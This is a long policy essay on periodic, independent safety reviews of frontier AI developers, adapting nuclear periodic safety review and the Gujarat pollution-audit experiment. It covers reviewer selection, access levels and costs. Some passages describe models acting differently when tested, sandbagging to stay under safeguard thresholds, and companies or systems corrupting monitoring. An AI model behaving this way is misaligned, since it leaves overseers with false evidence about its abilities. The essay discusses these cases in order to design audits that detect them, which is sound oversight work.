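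This position has some outside support. According to a report prepared for the NRC, the International Atomic Energy Agency sent a team of 20 senior experts in 2010. The team concluded that the American system sufficiently met the objectives of periodic reviews, but suggested that the NRC learn from other countries' results. NRC staff then examined a sample of foreign review summaries and concluded in 2015 that the American system would have found and corrected the same problems. Periodic reviews also aren't always more independent. Another NRC document notes that plant staff carry them out, whereas NRC inspectors work for the regulator.

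### Why continuous oversight may not be enough

The 2015 comparison is weak evidence. The NRC's own staff judged how their system would have performed, using summaries of problems that other people had already found. Having read a description of a fault makes it much easier to say that an inspector would have noticed it.

The American process also sets no fixed date for re-examining a plant's whole safety case. Licence renewal concentrates on the ageing of long-lived parts such as the reactor vessel. It leaves the adequacy of the current safety rules to everyday oversight, which can update them. An old design mistake may therefore survive if no event draws attention to it.

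The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Presentation to NRC Commission on Lessons from Fukushima* argued that inspections had missed serious weaknesses in flood protection. An event at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant later revealed more than 100 deficiencies, and nearly 50,000 gallons of water flooded a building at the St. Lucie plant. These cases are good evidence that inspectors can overlook a lot, but a careless periodic review could have missed the same things.

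Continuous oversight is also easy to reduce gradually. In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes to its inspections. Together with other changes from 2025 and a proposal on security, these cut baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC argues that plants have improved since 2000 and that some inspections took many hours but found very little. An NRC spokesperson told KEYT, a regional news site, that the agency could adjust the hours later "based on safety performance".

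That is a reasonable way to use inspectors' time, but it makes the data harder to interpret. The NRC expects to document fewer findings of very low significance under the new process, and a plant with fewer findings might be safer or might just be inspected less. A periodic review at a fixed depth would help to show which. In July the NRC (2026) also proposed more flexible rules for almost every stage of a plant's life, including licence renewal, so two of its substitutes for periodic reviews are changing at once.

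The commissioners kept one inspection on a schedule, the one that checks how well plants find and fix their own problems. They directed NRC staff to hold it every three years, with a smaller team and a narrower scope. Obadina and Siwy's *Inspection Procedure Changes* shows this as a change from a "reactive" inspection with no regular hours to one that averages 35 hours a year. Even a regulator that prefers continuous oversight apparently saw some value in checking corrective action before anything goes wrong.

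Relying on continuous oversight alone is harder to justify for AI than for nuclear plants. The NRC has legal powers, decades of operating experience and two resident inspectors at each plant. No AI regulator has comparable staff inside the developers' offices, and the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised will lack a regulator's powers. Monitoring by the companies that use AI is patchy too. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations actively monitored the AI systems they used. But AI changes so quickly that periodic reviews alone would also be inadequate.

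### Combining the two

Brundage and colleagues propose setting the frequency of each check by how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would study governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year. New releases, training runs and incidents would trigger separate reviews, while automated monitoring would follow daily changes in settings and behaviour. Once a year is a sensible starting point for the deep review, because an audit that takes several months would become almost continuous if it happened much more often.

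They also propose *live certification*. A certificate would name the model version, safety settings and type of deployment it covers, and would lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change. This would stop a developer from advertising an audit of a system that no longer exists. A material change is again hard to define. The certificate would hardly ever be valid if every small update counted, and it might never lapse if the developer decided which changes counted.

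Engineers can similarly keep updating a safety case throughout a system's life. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) calls this a *dynamic safety case*, a term it credits to Denney, Pai and Habli. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case may no longer be true. For example, an engineer might assume that a car's sensors miss fewer than one pedestrian in a million, then compare that figure with data from the road.

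An AI system's safety case might include the claim that a filter blocks at least 95% of malware requests. Testers would attack the filter every week with new prompts. If more than 5% got through two weeks in a row, the claim would be marked as unsupported in the safety case, and the operator would have to declare a trigger for an early review. The reviewer could then examine just the filter and the parts of the argument that depend on it, without repeating the whole review.

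*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) points out that engineers may have to change indicators and their thresholds as they learn from operation. But an operator could also raise a limit, for example from 5% to 10%, just to stop an alarm. The operator should therefore get the reviewer's approval before relaxing a threshold, and should record the reason.

A monitor that runs every minute makes T in the formula tiny, but q is zero for any fault the monitor doesn't measure. The yearly reviewers should therefore look first at the claims in the safety case that no indicator covers.

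## What the review must re-examine, and the access it needs

To find the claims that no indicator covers, reviewers need a list of everything the review should examine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides a detailed list in its current guide, *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-25, 2013). The agency has asked its member states to comment on a draft replacement, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants* (DS535).

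### How a nuclear periodic review works

The review happens about every ten years and should take no more than three. It starts with a *basis document*, which the operator writes and the regulator approves before anyone examines the plant. The document lists the review's topics, methods, deadlines and standards, and sets a cut-off date after which the reviewers ignore new standards and new information, because otherwise the review might never finish. The operator and the regulator also agree in advance on how to rank the findings, which makes it harder for the operator to call a problem minor after learning what it would cost to fix.

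The IAEA divides the review into 14 *safety factors*, in five groups:

- The plant itself: its design, the actual condition of its equipment, whether that equipment would work during an accident, and ageing.
- The safety analysis: what would happen in a set of assumed accidents, how likely accidents are, and which hazards the plant faces.
- Experience: the plant's safety record, and lessons from operating experience.
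- Management: organisation and safety culture, operating limits and procedures, human factors, and emergency planning.
- The environment: the plant's radiological effect on its surroundings.

For each factor, the reviewers compare the plant with today's standards as well as with its licence. For the design, they normally go through the standards clause by clause. A plant can meet every condition of its licence and still fall short of today's standards, because they have become stricter since it was licensed. The reviewers also reopen any exemptions the regulator once granted. An Illinois auditor will not have to do this kind of review.

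Where the plant falls short, the operator can plan an improvement, argue that no reasonably practicable improvement exists, or argue that none is necessary. If it finds no practicable improvement, it must revisit the problem later in case a solution has appeared. If it decides that no improvement is necessary, it records the reason and closes the matter. An operator that wants to stop dealing with a problem will prefer the last argument, so the IAEA wants it to justify its choice and seek the regulator's agreement.

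After the separate reviews, a team that includes some people who took no part in them makes a *global assessment* of whether the plant is fit to keep running. The team looks for problems that fall between two factors, and for weaknesses that are tolerable one at a time but not together. A strength can also make up for a weakness. If a reactor has no automatic protection against a slow and very unlikely fault, for example, staff with good procedures may be an acceptable substitute.

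The results go into a single improvement plan with dates and resources. The operator should complete most of the work well before the next review. If a repair will take a long time, the operator needs interim measures. If the risk is unacceptable, the operator should stop the affected operations until the repair or the interim measures are in place.

### What the operator's role gains and loses

Outside engineers find the faults in a dam review, but in a nuclear periodic review the operator finds them itself and takes sole responsibility for the result, which the regulator then assesses.

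Having the operator carry out the review has advantages. Its staff know the plant and have the records, so nobody has to negotiate access. They also learn about the plant's weaknesses directly, which probably makes them more willing to accept the findings. And a regulator needs fewer people to check a review than to carry one out.

The disadvantage is that the operator frames the questions, gathers the evidence and makes the first judgement of its own plant. The regulator can partly correct for this, because it approves the basis document and can repeat the operator's calculations with different software. IAEA's *Planning, Management and Conduct of Regulatory Safety Review and Assessment* (2025), a report on licensing new plants, describes the regulator's task as a "critical appraisal" of inspection results and incident reports as well as the company's own submissions. The regulator therefore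 has some evidence that the operator didn't select. The IAEA suggests bringing in outside specialists for safety culture and human factors, and it also offers a technical review of periodic review programmes.

Later reviews can be lighter than the first. The IAEA expects them to focus on what has changed, but reviewers must still explicitly consider whether the previous review remains valid. The reviewers at Oroville Dam relied too heavily on their predecessors. To avoid this, each AI review could trace a few old conclusions back to the original data, including some that nobody has questioned.

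The nuclear arrangement depends on a regulator with legal powers and enough experts. If AI companies copied it without one, they would get something like Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company both writes and approves. For now, the operator should instead write a self-assessment under each heading, and an outside reviewer should challenge it, repeat some of the tests and choose which claims to trace. METR's reviews of Anthropic did part of this.

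### A scope for deployed AI

Most of the nuclear safety factors have a counterpart in AI, and a review of a frontier developer could cover eight areas.

| Area | Nearest nuclear factor | What the reviewer examines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions and tools in use | Design; actual condition | Every model version in service, with its filters, tools, permissions and customers |
| Safeguards | Equipment that must work in an accident | Filters and refusals as they run today, while skilled people try to get past them |
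| Misuse and incident records | Safety record; operating experience | Suspended accounts, incidents, near misses and the company's explanations |
| Monitoring | Safety record | How much of the traffic the company watches, which alerts went off and what staff did |
| Internal deployment | None | Models that only employees use, what those models may do and who supervises them |
| Information security | None; the 2013 guide usually leaves it out | Who can reach the model weights, and the results of attempted break-ins |
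| Staffing and decision-making | Organisation; human factors; emergency planning | Release decisions, overruled objections, staff interviews and shutdown drills |
| Changes in outside knowledge | Hazards; current standards | New attack methods, research and other companies' incidents since the last review |

The list of versions is hard to get right. Brundage and colleagues warn of *portfolio blindness*, in which an auditor examines the best-known product while a riskier one goes unexamined. The riskier product might be a preview for business partners, a model adapted for one customer, or an internal tool with wider permissions than the public version. The reviewer should compare the company's list with its records of computing use, because unexplained use could come from an unlisted system. The first review may well turn up surprises, as at older nuclear plants, where the IAEA says a first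 review may show that the plant no longer matches its design documents.

Some areas need only one chapter covering all model families. At a plant with several reactors, the IAEA allows a common review of emergency planning but wants the condition of each reactor examined separately. A developer could likewise have a single review of its security and decision-making.

The review also has to cover the right kinds of harm. Brundage and colleagues name four: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and what they call emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They judge that the California and New York laws leave out the last kind entirely, so a reviewer who took the scope from those laws would miss it. They tested their list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, and it covered every case that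 involved both frontier AI and very significant harm. They deliberately exclude slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they leave to AI. That seems sensible for a review that ends in recommendations to one company, though somebody else should study those changes.

A global assessment is at least as important for AI as for nuclear power. One team might find that a filter correctly judges single messages, and another that a coding agent works reliably, but neither would notice that the agent can split a harmful task into many messages that each look harmless. Strengths can also make up for weaknesses. A developer might argue that it suspends abusive accounts so quickly that it hardly matters if the filter misses some harmful messages. The reviewer should accept this only after testing the filter and the suspensions together, for instance by measuring how much an attacker can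 extract before losing the account.

### Where the comparison with nuclear plants fails

A nuclear reviewer can check a pump against its drawings, and the drawings against an engineering standard. A frontier model has no equivalent drawings, and nobody can reliably work out from its weights how it will respond to a given request. Some developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, but these are goals, and an engineer could not use them to predict what a model will do.

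Frontier AI also has no good equivalent of the engineering standard. According to Brundage and colleagues, it has no universally accepted set of audit criteria that is detailed enough. The basis document for an AI review would therefore have to supply more of the criteria itself, such as the share of attacks that a filter must stop and the test that measures it. These could come from the safety case, the EU's Code of Practice, the company's promises and competitors' results. If two rivals' filters stop a well-known attack and the company's filter doesn't, that should count as a negative finding even if the company never promised to stop it.

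Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and to widen the scope when they discover something. The basis document should therefore set a minimum for the review and let the reviewer go beyond it. The cut-off date also needs adapting, because an AI review that ignored three years of new information would be worthless. The reviewers could decide at the start which versions to test, then have the operator list every later change just before they sign the report.

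Testing is the other big difference. A model may behave differently when it is being tested, as METR suspected of Claude Opus 4.6, whereas a valve works the same way whether or not an inspector is present. A model might also *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on a test, for example to avoid crossing a threshold that would trigger stricter safeguards. A developer can also distort the results by accident if its training data include questions similar to those in the test.

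A test that reveals a dangerous ability is more informative than one that doesn't. A model that writes working attack code in a test can write attack code, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have held back, or may have been asked in the wrong way. A safety case that depends on what the model can't do therefore needs more evidence than failed attempts.

Reviewers can reduce the risk of a model sandbagging, or deliberately holding back in tests, by keeping their tests private, making them resemble real use, and examining a version of the model from which the company has removed the safeguards. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of real use and, if they have access to its internal workings, look there for signs that it is holding back. None of these methods is sure to catch every case, so the report should give the reviewer's reasons for thinking that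 the model didn't sandbag.

### The four assurance levels

How much a reviewer can establish depends largely on access. With *black-box* access, the reviewer can only send requests to a model and read its responses. *White-box* access includes the weights and internal workings, and *grey-box* access lies between the two. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that combine access, time and method.

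| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety measures | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
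| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months | Grey-box access to key systems; sample logs; safety cases; records of decisions; interviews across departments | Negligence; test results that the company picked because they looked good | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
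| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice visits; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for what they can't test. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves but still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they mostly stop assuming this. AAL-4 draws on arms control and could be used, for example, to check whether the United States and China were keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

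Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest, as an illustration, that this group include any developer that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They leave open who should face AAL-3 and AAL-4, which they estimate could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic look closer to AAL-1, since they lasted weeks and focused on particular reports.

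AAL-1 isn't enough for a periodic safety review, because the auditor can conclude little about the company beyond the one system examined. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which a reviewer could work through most of the eight areas. Even at AAL-2, a developer could probably hide an internal model.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its filter blocks at least 95% of malware requests across all its products. A reviewer writes 1,000 such requests, and 30 (3%) get through. With a sample this large, the true failure rate for requests of this kind is probably between 2% and 4%, which is consistent with the claim. But this test alone can't establish that the claim holds for all the products.

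At AAL-1, the reviewer can say that over three weeks the filter missed 3% of these requests, in the version and settings the company provided. The reviewer can also switch the filter off to see how many requests the model would have refused anyway. But the company could have supplied a version with a stricter filter than its customers get, perhaps by mistake.

An AAL-2 reviewer can close that gap by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' outputs to confirm that the tested model is the one in public use. The reviewer also repeats a sample of the company's tests. This might reveal that the company left out requests in less common programming languages, where the filter misses 12%. The reviewer could then conclude that the claim holds for English requests to the two main products and fails for some others. The reviewer still can't vouch for products outside the sample.

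With AAL-3 access, the reviewer can follow requests through every product, find any route that bypasses the filter, and get an alert when the failure rate changes. This lets the reviewer support the claim for the whole company and keep it up to date, provided that the monitoring system reports accurately. AAL-4 adds protection against a company that tampers with the monitoring or secretly runs an unfiltered copy on other machines. Even an AAL-4 reviewer can't promise that the rate will still be 3% next month, because someone may discover a better attack before then.

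Records of real conversations would be better evidence than invented requests, but failures are hard to find in them. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 asks for malware and the filter misses 3% of those. A million conversations would contain about 100 such requests, and about 3 would get through. A reviewer who read 100,000 conversations at random would most likely find no failures, and could wrongly conclude that the filter was perfect. The reviewer would learn more by running a second, independently built filter over everything the first one let through, and then reading what it flags.

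### Objections to deeper access

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A reviewer who learns how a company trains its models knows things that competitors would pay for, and the same few reviewers may work for several competitors. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. Before a merger, for example, a *clean team* may study confidential information in a closed-off *clean room* and stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI reviewers could work on the company's premises or on monitored company laptops, with penalties for leaks. These measures can stop reviewers from taking documents away, but reviewers may still remember a useful idea when they work at the next company. A waiting period before working for a rival would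 help, but it would also shrink the pool of independent reviewers.

The security objection is stronger. Every additional person or connection gives thieves another way in, and Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers. But a reviewer rarely needs a copy of the weights, because the tests can run on the company's machines. *Secure enclaves*, sealed-off areas of a processor, could keep the weights hidden from the reviewer and the tests hidden from the company. The software group OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that weren't in real use. Developers can therefore reasonably hesitate to give white-box access to their best models, but they have a much weaker case for withholding decision records or refusing interviews.

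The 2013 nuclear guide generally excludes physical security from the periodic review because the subject is sensitive, and leaves it to national authorities. The draft omits this reasoning and, while it still lets operators review security separately, calls for the periodic review to cover the points where security and safety affect each other, such as a security procedure that would delay an emergency response. An AI review can't leave security out altogether, because a theft of the weights would make the tested safeguards irrelevant. A specialist team could do the detailed security review, as long as the lead reviewer sees its findings.

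The law sometimes limits access. Privacy rules may prevent reviewers from reading users' conversations, and export controls may exclude foreign nationals. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI tool could summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. Reviewers would then depend on the tool, so they should first test it on conversations whose contents they already know.

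The reviewer also needs to keep its tests secret, because a company that sees them can train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on the test material without the auditor's consent. Auditors can also plant distinctive text in the tests. If a later model reproduces it, the company has probably broken its promise.

Confidentiality also affects what outsiders learn from the review. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The company could publish a summary along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about what to remove.

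Companies will still refuse some requests. When a company refuses without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an *adverse inference*, as financial auditors can, which means holding the missing evidence against the company. If the developer in the example wouldn't let the reviewer see which products use the filter, the reviewer would report that the 95% claim was unsupported for any product the reviewer hadn't tested. The developer could keep its records private but could no longer rely on the claim in its safety case.

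## Choosing, paying and qualifying the reviewers

A reviewer with full access can still produce a misleading result. Suppose three honest teams would test the same malware filter in slightly different ways and find that it misses 2%, 4% and 6% of requests. An operator that knows their methods can hire the first team and truthfully announce an independent result of 2%. The public then sees only the most favourable of the three possible results.

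### How the operator can influence a finding

The operator's influence over a review depends on who selects the reviewer, who pays, who can veto or dismiss the reviewer, how long one reviewer may serve, and what other work the reviewer may sell to the operator.

The size of the fee matters as well as its source. A reviewer who pays for tests out of a fixed fee earns more by running fewer of them, and if the fee is too low, the reviewer will probably drop the slow and expensive tests first. If the operator pays only after it accepts the report, the reviewer also has a reason to settle disagreements quickly.

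An operator can effectively dismiss a reviewer by withdrawing access to the model. It may also have a veto over publication, as Anthropic had over METR's reviews. A reviewer who fears either outcome may write that a filter "could be improved" when the evidence shows that it fails. The operator needs some right to object to a reviewer, for example one who owns shares in a competitor. But it should object in writing, and somebody else should decide, as FERC does for dam reviewers.

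A returning reviewer knows the system and notices what has disappeared since the last review. After several years, though, it is mostly checking conclusions it has already approved, and finding a serious fault means admitting that it missed the fault before.

Other work creates a similar problem. A firm that helped design the filter would be reviewing its own product. Even unrelated consulting can influence the review if it pays more than the review does, since the firm might lose the larger contract by writing a harsh report.

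### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested several of these choices together in pollution audits, run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit by an outside firm, which each plant chose and paid. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and sent the plant and the regulator a report with recommendations.

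This system already had several safeguards. The regulator certified the auditors and renewed each team's certificate every two years. A team needed members with degrees in four relevant subjects and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates, and a plant that filed no audit risked closure.

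Even so, few people trusted the reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 ($800) at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and only skimmed them. Because the regulator wasn't following up on the audits, industry then went to court to abolish them, but failed.

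The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that had to file this type of audit. By lottery, the researchers put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work at most plants and leave a small profit.
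- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of plants just under the limit, while the colleges found 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed the plant to be within the limit.

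The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors still placed too many plants just under the limit for particles, so some misreporting remained. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain all of the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

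The dirtiest plants improved most, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator penalised plants. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up less than 10% of the regulator's actions when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the plant expected a serious penalty.

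Because the researchers introduced the rules as a package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could accept both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

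The reform cost around $1,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300, but this figure depends on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does. They also warn that two years is a short trial and that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator nor the auditor has any say, and the plant pays a fixed amount. India's national rules of 2025 also allocate audits at random, as Govindarajan explains in *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules don't mention the conflict of interest that payment can create. If companies can still bargain with their auditors over fees,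 random assignment alone will probably do less than the full package did.

### Which parts could work for AI

Repeat checks should transfer well to AI, and may even work better there, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model and filter that the reviewer tested, whereas a plant's smoke varies from day to day. A second team could rerun a fifth of the tests a week later. If the first team found that the filter missed 3% of requests and the second found 12% for the same kinds of request, the first would have to explain the difference.

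These checks suit measurable claims. If one team reports that managers ignore bad news, a second team may disagree in good faith, and neither has a measurement that would settle the question. Paying the teams for agreement would then reward them for guessing what the other will say.

Paying AI reviewers from a central fund could work too, but they would still depend on the company for access. In Gujarat, a plant had to let the auditor in or risk closure. AI developers might refuse to admit a reviewer paid by the fund, so a law or binding contract has to give reviewers the right of access.

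Random assignment is the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. The experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year. Suppose AI has five qualified teams, but two have recently worked for the developer and a third is busy reviewing its main rival. The result of a lottery between the remaining two would be easy to predict. Sorting five teams into quartiles by performance also makes no sense, and disqualifying one would remove a fifth of the supply.

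Changing reviewers every year would also waste time, because each new one would have to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where learning a client's business takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing. For AI, a single, non-renewable three-year term would be a reasonable compromise. The reviewer would have time to learn the system and would not be tempted to soften findings to win another contract. The incoming team should overlap with the outgoing one for a few weeks to learn about doubts that were left out of the final report.

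Finance hasn't gone that far in the United States. Duflo and colleagues report that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, supported compulsory rotation of auditors in the debate over the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act didn't adopt rotation, but it did restrict the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit. AI developers could accept the same restriction for their reviewers now, because it doesn't require more reviewers.

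Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent US history that even very concentrated audit markets need oversight to stay reliable. A small market may still help, because a well-known reviewer has more to lose from a public mistake.

### When a public body should do the review

The regulator in Gujarat had private firms collect the evidence. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to decide when a government should use private auditors for AI and when it should do the work itself. It compares nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States, including those for aviation, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants.

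Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing in industries where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the evidence was sensitive. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market. Private auditors did more where there were many products to check and the tests were routine, as with radio devices.

Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into three steps:

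1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is critical, the company being audited shouldn't choose the auditor.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could acquire them efficiently.
3. Match the audit to a suitable type of auditor.

For AI, they would have public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive tests, such as testing whether a model with its safeguards removed can help build a weapon. Private firms could examine governance, most security systems and standard question-and-answer tests, while a public body accredits the firms and sets quality rules. Outside experts could also help with the most sensitive tests if a public body appointed them. By this reasoning, METR could test a model for dangerous abilities on behalf of a regulator, but not if the developer picked it as a reviewer.

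The proposal is based on what governments do, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how well any of the nine systems works. For example, they cite aviation as a case of heavy public involvement, but that system certified the Boeing 737 MAX. They also don't cover what happens after an audit, including who should check the follow-up.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff. They scaled staff numbers from other industries to an American AI industry worth $25 billion, which gave 600 to 900 people based on aviation and 100 to 200 based on medical devices. The method is very rough, as they admit, because a company that doubles its revenue doesn't necessarily have twice as many models to test. Their estimate that one threat may need up to a dozen auditors is easier to use. A review covering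 ten such threats would occupy about 120 people if all the tests ran at once, or far fewer if the same teams worked through them in turn.

Since 2024, American policy has mostly done the opposite, having developers hire their own auditors. The Illinois audits and the White House accord both do this, even for the most dangerous tests. The EU is closer to the proposal, because its AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

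### The evaluators available today

Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge an AI audit needs, and that those who do often receive generous offers from the companies they would audit. These offers can affect a review even when the reviewer turns them down, since someone who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The dam rules bar reviewers who worked for the owner in the previous two years. AI reviewers also need to wait, perhaps a year, before joining the company they reviewed.

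Such rules shrink an already small pool of qualified reviewers. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, spent seven years at OpenAI and left in October 2024. A two-year bar would have kept him from reviewing the company until October 2026, although few outsiders know it better. In January 2026 he announced AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes audits and works on standards for them but doesn't carry them out. He told Kahn that audit teams could combine people from accounting firms, cybersecurity firms, AI safety non-profits and universities. A former employee on such a team could explain how the company works while colleagues judged their old projects.

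AVERI's funding shows how hard it is to find funders with no stake in the outcome. Its donors include a specialist AI insurer, which writes standards and wants audits to check compliance with them, and current and former employees of frontier developers. AVERI disclosed these donations, and because it does no audits, it has less opportunity to favour anyone. An auditor with the same donors would need stricter rules.

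Evaluators who test models usually work under contracts with the developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, said evaluators had told her that they watch what they say because they want the companies to invite them back. Her account is second-hand, and she didn't name a finding that anyone had softened. But the evaluators' worry is about access as well as money, so it would apply even to an unpaid evaluator.

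Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared the situation to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio says Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

Evaluators have begun to set conditions of their own. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions covering access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside (Dave, Truong and colleagues, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026). In September 2026 more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards. They urged developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that developers admit several evaluation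 groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff.

Using several review groups would make it harder for a company to benefit from one lenient reviewer or to punish a strict one. It would also require more of the scarce reviewers and give more outsiders access to secrets. The company could limit both problems by having one group do the full review and a second repeat the most important tests. Under the letter's standards, the company would still choose the groups.

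Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. But Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests done for show. Both could be right, depending on whether the law requires a completed form or measured results that a second team can check.

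### Four ways to arrange it

| Arrangement | Cost | Speed | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator hires anyone it likes | About $300,000 for a light audit to $1 million or more for a deep one | Fast; work starts once the contract is signed | The operator can shop for a lenient reviewer and drop a strict one |
| Operator hires from an approved list | The same fees, plus the cost of running the list | Fast once the list exists | The operator can still choose the most lenient name on the list |
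| Regulator assigns, and a levy on developers pays | The same fees, plus repeat checks and administration | Slow to set up, then fast if reviewers are on standing contracts | Too few reviewers without conflicts; the regulator may choose badly |
| Public institute reviews | Salaries for a large permanent staff | Slow to build up; later depends on the queue | Hard to recruit and keep experts; exposed to budget cuts and political pressure |

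Gujarat had essentially this kind of approved list before the experiment. Certification kept out people without the right degrees but did little to stop plants from buying good results. AI evaluators may behave better because they work under more public attention than auditors of textile plants did. Still, California's registry should give little reassurance while the operator chooses a reviewer from it and pays them.

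Having a regulator assign the reviewers is the best option for the yearly deep review, and it needn't cost developers much. Suppose ten developers each need a $1 million review and a second team repeats a fifth of the work. The fund would have to raise $12 million a year, plus administration. Even if every developer had barely passed the $500 million revenue threshold in the Illinois law, $12 million would be 0.24% of their combined revenue. The levy should depend on revenue, not on the findings, so that a developer can't lower its bill by getting an easy review.

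A public institute costs much more to run. AVERI's budget of $13 million for 14 staff over two years is about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, an institute with 200 auditors would cost about $93 million a year, although governments usually pay less. The expense is easier to justify for tests that involve weapons or state secrets, where staff need security clearances anyway. An institute could do those tests and pass its findings to the assigned reviewer.

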